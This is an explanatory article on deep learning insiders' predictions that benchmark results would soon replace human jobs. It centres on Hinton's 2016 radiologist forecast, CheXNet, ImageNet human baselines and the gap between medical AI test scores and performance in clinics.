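# Forecasts by deep learning insiders that benchmark success would soon replace human work

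## What a forecast from a benchmark to the workplace assumes

Deep learning trains a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, to do a task by learning from examples. Since 2012 it has driven most of the familiar progress in artificial intelligence, including software that labels photographs, translates, drives and writes code. Several times since the mid-2010s, people who build these systems have taken a strong test result or an impressive demonstration as a sign that machines would replace a whole group of workers within a few years. The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Other forecasts were that driverless taxis would be common by about 2020, or that machines would replace translators, programmers or office workers. Some of these forecasts were premature, some nearly came true, and some cannot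 be judged yet.

These forecasts came from insiders, who build deep learning systems or lead an organisation that does. They all inferred that if a system matches people on a test, it will soon do their work.

The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. Developers train a system on one collection of examples and score it on a test set kept out of the training. The score is an accuracy (the share of cases it gets right) or an error rate (the share it gets wrong). To compare the system with people, a person does the same cases, and that person's score is the human baseline.

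The last step in the inference is replacement, a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because a system does their work. Deployment comes between benchmark success and replacement, and means the routine use of a system in real work rather than in a test, demonstration or pilot. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployment" more loosely to mean making a system available to users in real-world settings. The stricter sense suits forecasts about jobs better, because a system that is available but little used does not replace workers.

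### ImageNet and the confidence of 2016

Much of the confidence of 2016 came from one benchmark, ImageNet, which contains over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts that online workers labelled the photographs by hand. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. The organisers withheld the labels of the test pictures. An entry made five guesses for each picture and scored an error only if all five were wrong.

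The winning error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 a deep neural network won with 16.4%, while the best rival team had 26.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that by 2014, when the winning error was 6.7%, all the top contestants used networks of the same family. ResNet, the very deep network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) describe in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, won in 2015 with an error of 3.57%, less than a quarter of the 2012 figure. It also took first place in the contest's tasks of finding and outlining objects, so the gain was hardly specific to one scoring rule.

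Meanwhile, the machines' error rate had fallen below the human rate of 5.1%. A Microsoft Research team reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) and believed it was the first published result below the human figure. Accounts of the period often credit ResNet, whose results came ten months later. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

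The 5.1% human error rate is one person's score. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked the user to choose five. Their first annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, got 6.8% of the same 1,500 wrong, so the trained person was still ahead then. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list. On the 204 pictures that both people labelled, counting a picture as correct if either person got it right would give an error rate of 2.4%, about half of GoogLeNet's on those pictures. "Human level" could therefore have been anything from 2.4% to 12.0%. Karpathy, then at Stanford,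 wrote the public version of the labelling page, which gives 5.1% as the score of "our best annotators" after a lot of training.

The first annotator's error rate is based on only about 76 mistakes, so it has a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way. The lead of 0.16 points in February 2015 was well within that margin, but ResNet's lead of 1.5 points exceeded it.

The person and the machine also failed on different pictures. Most of the first annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions (the list has more than 120 breeds of dog) or forgotten categories. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as a pair of sunglasses on a standing figure, and the annotator made no mistakes of that kind. A system could therefore beat the person on average by being better at telling dog breeds apart. The Microsoft team warned that a better score on this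 dataset did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. It reported that its system still failed on 49% of the pictures of letter openers, while making no errors in 113 other categories.

### Ng's one-second rule

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Andrew Ng (2016) stated the inference in its most general form. Ng had founded the Google Brain team and was then running an AI group of about 1,200 people at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. He told executives, as a rule of thumb, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". His three examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

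Ng qualified the rule in the article. He said the kinds of AI then in use were extremely limited, stressed how much data they needed, and noted that one-second tasks are often part of a larger business process that a company would have to work out for itself. He also named job displacement as the biggest harm that AI was likely to do to individuals in the short term.

Ng repeated the rule in an interview with Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2017). In *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, his company's page on a 2017 conference talk, the rule covers "anything" a typical person can do in under a second. In another talk that year, known from a listener's transcript titled *AI is the new electricity*, he called the rule highly imperfect but extended it to longer work. He argued that a security guard strings together a lot of one-second judgments, so AI could automate a lot of the guard's job too.

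The last step in the forecast goes from a task to a job. A job is all the activities a worker is paid for, and a task is only one of them, such as watching a video feed. A security guard also walks the building, talks to the person on the video and answers for what happens next. Even when the task is only to watch the feed, the time a person needs to make a judgment is a poor guide to how strange the inputs can get or how much harm a wrong answer can do.

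### Four claims

A forecast that runs from a benchmark to an occupation makes at least four claims:

1. The system beats people on the test.
2. It holds up on real inputs, rare ones included.
3. It fits the workflow, the law and the payment rules of the occupation.
4. It does enough of the job that employers need fewer people.

The first assumption depends on which people took the test and under what conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions and tools as the machine, and drawing them from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For a forecast about an occupation, the natural comparison is with a narrower group, the people who hold the job. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concludes that claims of superhuman performance on language tests lacked adequate grounding,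 and recommends that testers report how many people they used, how they trained them and how they computed the human score. Russakovsky and colleagues had already reported these details for ImageNet, but they are lost when a result is described only as "human-level".

On ImageNet the first claim came true, though on a stricter reading it took longer than the 2015 headlines suggest. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) rescored models and people against corrected labels that allow several right answers for a picture. Two recent models beat the best human labeller, who reached 97.4% over all categories. An earlier study using the same human answers had found people ahead. On objects, excluding plants and animals, the labeller reached 99.0% and still had a slight lead.

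The second claim is about field performance, which is how well a system does with the inputs and users it meets in real work. Those inputs usually differ from the data used to train and test the system, a difference called distribution shift. Even a very mild shift can lower accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the accuracy of existing models fell by 11% to 14% on a new test set, which researchers built by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

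Researchers disagree about how much of that drop was real failure. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new pictures, which suggests that the new ones were not simply harder. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to pictures that show several things when the answer key accepts only one. Both can be right if the people in the experiment got credit for any valid answer and the models did not. Some of the drop was probably real failure, but less than the first figures implied.

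One finding of the same experiment favours the insiders. The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new pictures, and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one, so better scores did mean better systems. This needs qualifying for the later years, because Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected more careful labels and found that the gains of the newest models shrank substantially when measured with them. But the scores did not show what level of performance to expect elsewhere.

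A system's performance on rare inputs is even harder to judge from a test. These inputs make up the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A kind that occurs once in 100,000 cases will appear about once in a test set of 100,000 pictures, so a system can fail on it without any visible change in its score.

Newer systems have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which general-purpose AI performs impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, partly because some models have trained on the questions later used to test them. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases, including a widely used hospital model that did well in its developer's own validation but then missed 67% of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mondal and Bhardwaj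 chose the cases to illustrate the gap, so the collection is good evidence of the forms it takes but very weak evidence of how often it occurs.

The third claim covers integration limits, the obstacles outside the model: workflow, law, liability, insurance, payment and users' habits. The law may require a licensed person's signature. An insurer may decline to cover a machine's decisions, or a health system may have no set fee for them. Greater accuracy can help persuade the people who set such rules, but it does not by itself change the rules. Training neural networks for a living gives a person no special knowledge of how fast legislators or hospital managers act. Ng's remark about the larger business process also falls under this claim.

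The fourth claim can be false even when the other three are true. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) documents rapid and widespread gains on text-based work, but it predicts that many jobs will change rather than disappear, with AI taking the tasks that suit it and workers keeping the rest. A test of separate tasks cannot settle whether this will happen. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) points out that near parity with people on particular kinds of task does not show whether a system can complete a whole project.

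Employment also depends on demand. If demand for a service rises strongly when the service becomes cheaper or faster, a system that halves the labour in each unit of work may lead customers to order twice as many units, leaving employment unchanged. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) cites an argument from economic research that automation can raise the demand for labour by creating new tasks or by making workers more productive at the old ones.

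### What the claims do to a forecast

Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks each claim 70% likely to come true within five years, given that the ones before it do. The chance of the whole forecast is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24,

or 24%. If the system has already beaten people on the test, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to 34%. To be 70% confident of replacement, the forecaster would need to be about 91% confident of every step. Someone who finds each step more likely than not can easily feel that the conclusion is too, and it need not be.

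This kind of arithmetic can also make replacement look too unlikely. It treats all four claims as necessary, but employers may accept a service that is worse than a person's if it is much cheaper, and jobs would then disappear even though the first claim never came true. People who split a forecast into steps are also tempted to give each step a modest probability out of caution, and multiplying enough modest probabilities makes any outcome look unlikely. The 24% is best taken as a reason to examine each claim separately.

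In the cases below, each claim gets its own verdict, so an insider can be right about the technology and wrong about what would happen in the hospital. If a forecast named a date, the verdict includes the lag, meaning how long after that date the forecast came true, if it has. Ng's forecast for the "near future" names no date, so it has no lag and nobody can show that it was late.

A lag also depends on what counts as the forecast coming true. For cars, the standard is driverless operation, which means that no one in the car, and no one watching over that car alone, is responsible for taking control. A taxi with a safety driver behind the wheel does not meet this standard, however rarely the driver steps in.

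People remember famous forecasts that failed and seldom revisit those that came true, so the share of failures among well-known forecasts tends to overstate how often insiders are wrong. Ng's article listed web search, advertising, e-commerce and logistics among the fields that AI was already transforming in 2016, yet hardly anyone now cites an old prediction about advertising software as a success. The forecasts about radiologists and drivers stayed in memory partly because people were still doing those jobs.

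## The 2016 forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. On 27 October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hinton was a leading authority on image recognition who worked at the University of Toronto and Google, and he had co-designed the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

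Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, held the conference at the university's business school. Hinton spoke on a panel with fellow researchers Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.

*Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, an online discussion, slightly paraphrases Hinton as saying that deep learning would win "because it can get a lot more experience". A network can train on the archives of many hospitals, which hold more scans than a radiologist could read in a career. Hinton added that it might take ten years, but "we've got plenty of radiologists already". Retellings often leave out the ten-year possibility and so give the deadline as October 2021 instead of October 2026.

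The remark seems to have surprised few people in the room. Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), an attendee's report, describes it as a joke Hinton "frequently made", that radiologists' jobs would be gone in five years. Steve Jurvetson, the investor who moderated the panel, left it out of the notes he posted that day, *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning* (2016). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* notes that Sutton nods in the video. Bengio did mention that image models "cheat" by relying on surface regularities, a weakness that bears on the forecast. He said greenery in the background, for example, makes a network more likely to report a wild animal. When Jurvetson asked Salakhutdinov how soon machines would converse naturally, Bengio joked that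 serious scientists don't give timelines.

### The prediction and the advice

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but whether the advice was sound depended on much that was outside it.

The advice was at least consistent with his dates. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that an American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology and one or two more in a subspecialty. Someone who entered medical school in 2016 would finish in 2026 or 2027, around the later of Hinton's two dates. That student's training would have been wasted if machines were going to read every scan by then and reading scans was the whole job.

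Training radiologists whom nobody needs wastes some doctors' time, but a country that stops training them and then finds it still needs them has to wait at least five years for new medical graduates to qualify. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists therefore required much more confidence than his prediction did, and he gave no separate argument for the advice.

### Obermeyer, Emanuel and Ng

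Two physicians had published a similar forecast four weeks earlier. In *Predicting the Future*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" in "years, not decades". They argued that these doctors mostly interpret digital images, which can go straight into an algorithm, and that an algorithm performs as well at 2 a.m. as at 9 a.m. They added that software could already replace the second of two radiologists who read the same mammogram.

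They were more careful than Hinton in some ways. They forecast the loss of much of the work, but not of the whole profession, and warned that a model can look better than it is unless its developers test it on patients from other populations or periods. They also expected general diagnosis to take longer to automate than image reading, partly because developers would have to build and validate a separate model for each diagnosis. Radiology turned out to need many separate models too. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, notes that most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

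On 17 November 2017, Andrew Ng, who had proposed the one-second rule, asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be "worried about their jobs" and announced that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists", according to Practical Patient Care. Although he phrased the first part as a question, readers took it as a forecast.

### CheXNet

Ng's claim rested on a system from his Stanford group. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 121-layer network that takes a single frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. The team started with a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, then trained it further on 98,637 X-rays from a public collection of 112,120. Software had extracted the collection's labels from written radiology reports.

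For the test, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience independently labelled another 420 X-rays. The team compared them with the model on the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of X-rays flagged as pneumonia that do show it) with recall *R* (the share of X-rays showing pneumonia that the reader flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high.

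| Reader | F1 score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 | 0.309 to 0.453 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 | 0.282 to 0.428 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 | 0.291 to 0.435 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 | 0.390 to 0.492 |
| Average of the radiologists | 0.387 | 0.330 to 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 | 0.387 to 0.481 |

Rajpurkar and colleagues put the model's lead over the average radiologist at 0.051, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.084 that only just excludes zero. One of the four radiologists scored higher than the model. Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), had reported that CheXNet outperformed all four, but it used a different comparison, which treated the radiologists' majority vote as the correct answer.

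Neither comparison had an independent record of which patients had pneumonia. In the comparison shown above, each score is the average of four F1 scores, each calculated by treating another reader's labels as the truth. The model's score therefore measures its agreement with the four radiologists, and each radiologist's score measures agreement with the other three and the model. A network trained on labels from many reports may learn something close to radiologists' average opinion. It could then agree with each radiologist more than they agree with one another without being right more often.

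Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, asked whether four radiologists were representative of the profession, according to Synced's *Andrew Ng, Lior Pachter & Gary Marcus Twitter Joust on AI Radiology* (2018). The statistics support his objection, because Rajpurkar and colleagues computed the confidence intervals by drawing random samples from the 420 X-rays 10,000 times. The intervals therefore measure how much the result depends on the choice of X-rays, but not on the choice of radiologists. With four radiologists from one university, the error from that choice could easily be larger than the lead of 0.051.

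Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and doctoral student, examined the training collection and judged its labels too inaccurate for training medical systems, in a review quoted by the blog aqsalose. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* later acknowledged problems with the same labels. These problems weaken the pneumonia comparison less than they weaken the pneumonia paper's other claim, that the model beat earlier systems on all 14 diseases in the collection. The radiologists had given the 420 X-rays in the pneumonia comparison new labels, but the 14-disease test used the original labels as the correct answers.

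The test also left out information that radiologists normally use. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that neither the radiologists nor the model saw the patient's history or a side view, which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require. A radiologist may call an abnormality pneumonia if the patient has a fever and a cough, and use a vaguer term for the same abnormality otherwise. The comparison was fair in that both lacked this information, but it was a poor guide to which would do better in a hospital.

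Much of the criticism was aimed more at the suggestion about jobs than at the model. Matthew Lungren, a radiologist on the team, had told Kubota that the aim was to help people interpret X-rays. Synced reports that Ng announced more modest results for bone X-rays in May 2018. A new network was comparable to the best radiologist on fingers and wrists but worse on the elbow, forearm, hand, upper arm and shoulder. The biologist Lior Pachter said this contradicted the earlier post. The two systems looked for different things, so the results did not quite conflict, but the new ones showed how much a system's performance relative to radiologists can depend on the body part.

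### Dissent at the time

A month after Hinton's remark, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told the radiologists' annual meeting that AI would strengthen their profession and not make it obsolete, as RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reported. That is what one would expect to hear at a meeting of radiologists. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb had less of a stake. In their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) they discussed Hinton's statement and concluded that people would keep five roles, at least in the short and medium term:

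- choosing which image to take
- using live images during medical procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- overruling the machine, perhaps because of something it has no information about.

The three economists left open whether radiologists, other specialists or some new occupation would fill these roles, so they were not forecasting that radiologists would thrive. Gans admits he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it, and says he and his co-authors reached a different view because they researched what radiologists do.

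Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who co-wrote the CheXNet paper, disagreed with the forecast. The New Republic quotes him as saying that "radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't". He was predicting which radiologists would have work, and he could be right whether their number rose or fell.

### Radiologists since 2016

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, went from about 260 radiologists to more than 400. Journalists often cite the Mayo Clinic, but the national figure is a much better test of the forecast.

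Training also continued. American programmes offered a record 1,208 residency places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high, according to Gans, again quoting Mousa. In May 2026 a recruiting platform found 7,469 active job advertisements for radiologists, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Advertisements are only a rough measure of empty posts, but rising pay is also a sign of a shortage. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Mousa gives an average of $520,000, about 48% above the 2015 level without adjusting for inflation. That figure is probably for 2024, since a 9% rise to $571,000 implies about $524,000 the year before.

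The most prominent projection comes from a professional body, the American College of Radiology. It expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is about 0.8% a year, slightly slower than in the past decade. A projection of supply does not show how many radiologists hospitals will want.

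Some articles illustrate the failure of Hinton's forecast with a shortage of radiologic technologists, who operate the imaging machines and do not need a medical degree, or even a bachelor's degree. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size normally would. Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, who read the scans, so a shortage of technologists neither supports nor refutes it.

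### Whether the forecast caused the shortage

Some doctors suspect that the forecast proved false because it scared students away, and it does seem to have scared some. In December 2017 Ng posted a letter from a doctor three years into radiology training who asked, "Should I quit and do something else?", according to Axios' *Should this radiology student quit school?* (2017). The trainee in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Robert Wachter reports in *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from his 2026 book on AI in healthcare, that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of American radiology residency places in 2020, and that the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled by 2024.

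This is far from evidence of a national shortage. A programme can give a place that no US graduate wants to someone who trained abroad, so the 41% reflects who became a radiologist rather than how many people did. Wachter says the programmes were "massively competitive" before the forecast but gives no earlier percentage, so the size of the fall is unclear. Students also respond to pay and job openings, and Wachter credits both for the recovery.

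Hinton's forecast could have contributed slightly to the shortage, because people who avoided radiology between 2018 and 2020 would have begun to practise from about 2023. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and attributes the wider growth in demand for healthcare to an ageing population and broader insurance coverage. Because the workforce grew by only 10% in a decade, there would probably have been a shortage even without Hinton's forecast.

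### Hinton's own explanations

In 2023, according to *The New Republic*, Hinton revised the date of his forecast, predicting that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. According to the summary in AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and a radiologist to interpret most images together.

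His words in 2016 only partly support this. "Do better than radiologists" can mean better at reading images, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if he meant the whole job. The same is true of his remark that year that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

He gave a fuller account in June 2026 to Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, in an episode called *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. In an excerpt, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he describes the forecast as "way early" and gives two reasons. The first is that demand is elastic, so when AI makes scans cheaper to read, hospitals do more of them and still need the radiologists. The second is that he did not know enough about the job. His "model for radiologist" was a former student with a medical degree who "didn't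 particularly like people" and had found work interpreting scans all day without talking to anyone.

He also recalled the 2016 remark as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement, but the Toronto conference was public, and a video of it exists. He made the joke often, so he may have been thinking of another occasion.

Elastic demand is a weaker explanation of the past decade than it sounds. Cheaper reading could lead to more scans, but AI had done little to make reading cheaper. The trainee in The New Republic had a workstation with one rudimentary AI package in 2024, and Wachter reports that most radiologists do not find that current tools make them more efficient, except for tools that screen for a single disease. The growth in scans must therefore have had mostly other causes. Elastic demand may well protect radiologists' jobs later, when AI saves them a lot of time.

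The story of the former student also needs qualifying. Gans repeats an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two observational studies and found that performing and interpreting imaging exams took 66.7% of the time, while talking to patients took 0.2%. His figure includes hands-on procedures, which may explain some of the gap, and it rests on only 15 observed doctors, mostly in academic hospitals. Even so, a radiologist who hardly ever talks to patients may be less unusual than Hinton now thinks. Employment held up mainly because machines were not yet reading scans on their own. If two-thirds of the job is reading or close to it, the other tasks alone cannot explain why employment held up.

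Hinton still makes forecasts of this kind. He told Kantrowitz that AI will replace all call centre workers because demand for call centres is not very elastic. He said he did not know for sure whether there will be fewer radiologists than today.

### The forecast on the four claims

Systems have beaten radiologists on tests of particular findings, so the first of the four claims is partly true. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foresight, because radiologists now have a machine colleague "that matches or exceeds their performance". That is too generous if it refers to everything a radiologist looks for in a scan. Wachter describes a demonstration where a system found a fracture in one bone of the forearm but missed another an inch away, in a bone it had not been trained to check. A CT scan of someone with unexplained weight loss could show any of hundreds of diseases, and the radiologist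 has to look for all of them.

The second claim, that the systems still perform well on real patients, has a mixed record in hospitals. The third has failed so far, at least in the United States, where Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. The fourth is false to date, since there are more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists had not been replaced by the five-year date, and they are in short supply at the ten-year date, so the lag is still growing and its eventual length is unknown.

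The best defence of Hinton separates his prediction from his advice, as Gans does, and judges only the prediction. On that reading, he forecast that machines would become better at reading images within ten years. According to Smithsonian magazine, American regulators had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. This is roughly ten times the number Hinton gave Kantrowitz. Clearance does not show that a device outperforms a radiologist, but no other medical field has moved as far in the direction he predicted. Wachter thinks the forecast was badly wrong on timing, but he suspects that over several decades hospitals will come to need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more scans.

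Langlotz's figures could bring a fall in employment closer than that. He went through radiologists' tasks one by one, using published evidence where it existed and his own judgment elsewhere, and projected that AI would cut the hours they need to work by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He concluded that job losses are unlikely because the growing number of scans will more than make up for this. But to offset a 33% cut, the amount of work has to grow by a factor of

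1 / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 1.49,

or 49%, in those five years. Langlotz reports that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, which is about 41% per five years. At that rate the need for radiologists would fall by around 5%. He regards his projection as the upper end of what is likely, because hospitals will not all adopt every tool, and the present shortage could absorb a fall of that size. With slower growth in scanning, or faster adoption, it might not.

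## How medical image readers performed once they left the test set

A year after CheXNet, another group (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) built pneumonia models of the same design and tested them on X-rays from hospitals whose images the models had not been trained on. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. One was the public collection used for CheXNet, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. The others were Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

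They scored the models by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random X-ray without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All the test X-rays were new to the models.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
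| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on X-rays from where they were trained. The largest fall was from 0.931 to 0.815, when the model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH was tested in Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well that model performed, because it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did about as well in Indiana as at either original site.

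Pooling X-rays from the two hospitals inflated the score. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so a model could do well on the pooled test by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, though most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

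To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on patients from those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the score there to 0.899 and lowered the score in Indiana to 0.641. Bengio had mentioned the same weakness on the panel with Hinton, with greenery as the misleading cue instead of a metal token.

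Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays every time because the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference in machines only when they looked through the images afterwards.

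The study's Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 0.815 could plausibly be anything from 0.745 to 0.885, and the two comparisons that showed no significant loss may have missed a real one. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so some of the difference between hospitals was a difference in labelling. In practice, a threshold low enough to catch 38 of Indiana's 39 cases would also have produced about 2,900 false alarms among the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia.

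Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Yet 38% of the 2024 models with a reported number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurred, dark or oddly angled images and cases where the diagnosis is doubtful. A radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks on a scan.

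### Google's retinopathy model in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Screening means photographing the back of the eye and referring the patients who need treatment. A month after Hinton's remark about radiologists, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) reported in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* that a Google network identified these patients about as well as eye doctors. They had trained it on 128,175 photographs from the United States and India, each graded by three to seven doctors.

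The test was much stronger than CheXNet's. It used two new sets of photographs, one from American screening sites and one from three French hospitals, and the correct answer was the majority view of seven or eight ophthalmologists. The AUC was 0.991 on the American set and 0.990 on the French one. At the setting meant for screening, the network's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it detected) was 97.5% on the American set and 96.1% on the French one, and its specificity (the share of healthy eyes it identified as healthy) was 93.4% and 93.9%. The network performed about as well on the French photographs even though it had not trained on any, so distribution shift had very little effect here.

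The accuracy figures covered only photographs that the ophthalmologists judged gradable. These made up 99.8% of the French set but 88.4% of the American one, which came from routine screening. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reported a later test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national programme, all gradable. Compared with the programme's human graders, the model cut the rate of missed cases by 23% and raised the false-positive rate by 2%.

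Google then put the system into Thai clinics, where nurses had been sending photographs to a distant specialist and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics. They describe a mismatch between the image quality the model required and what the clinics could produce.

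MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also had to upload each image over the internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

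When the model rejects an image, the patient is referred to a specialist, so the disease is not missed and the model's sensitivity does not fall. But the referral uses the specialist's time, which the software was supposed to save, and Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. The 2016 test could not have measured this added workload, because it excluded ungradable images from the score.

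During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images with the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This helped patients but put a specialist back into the process.

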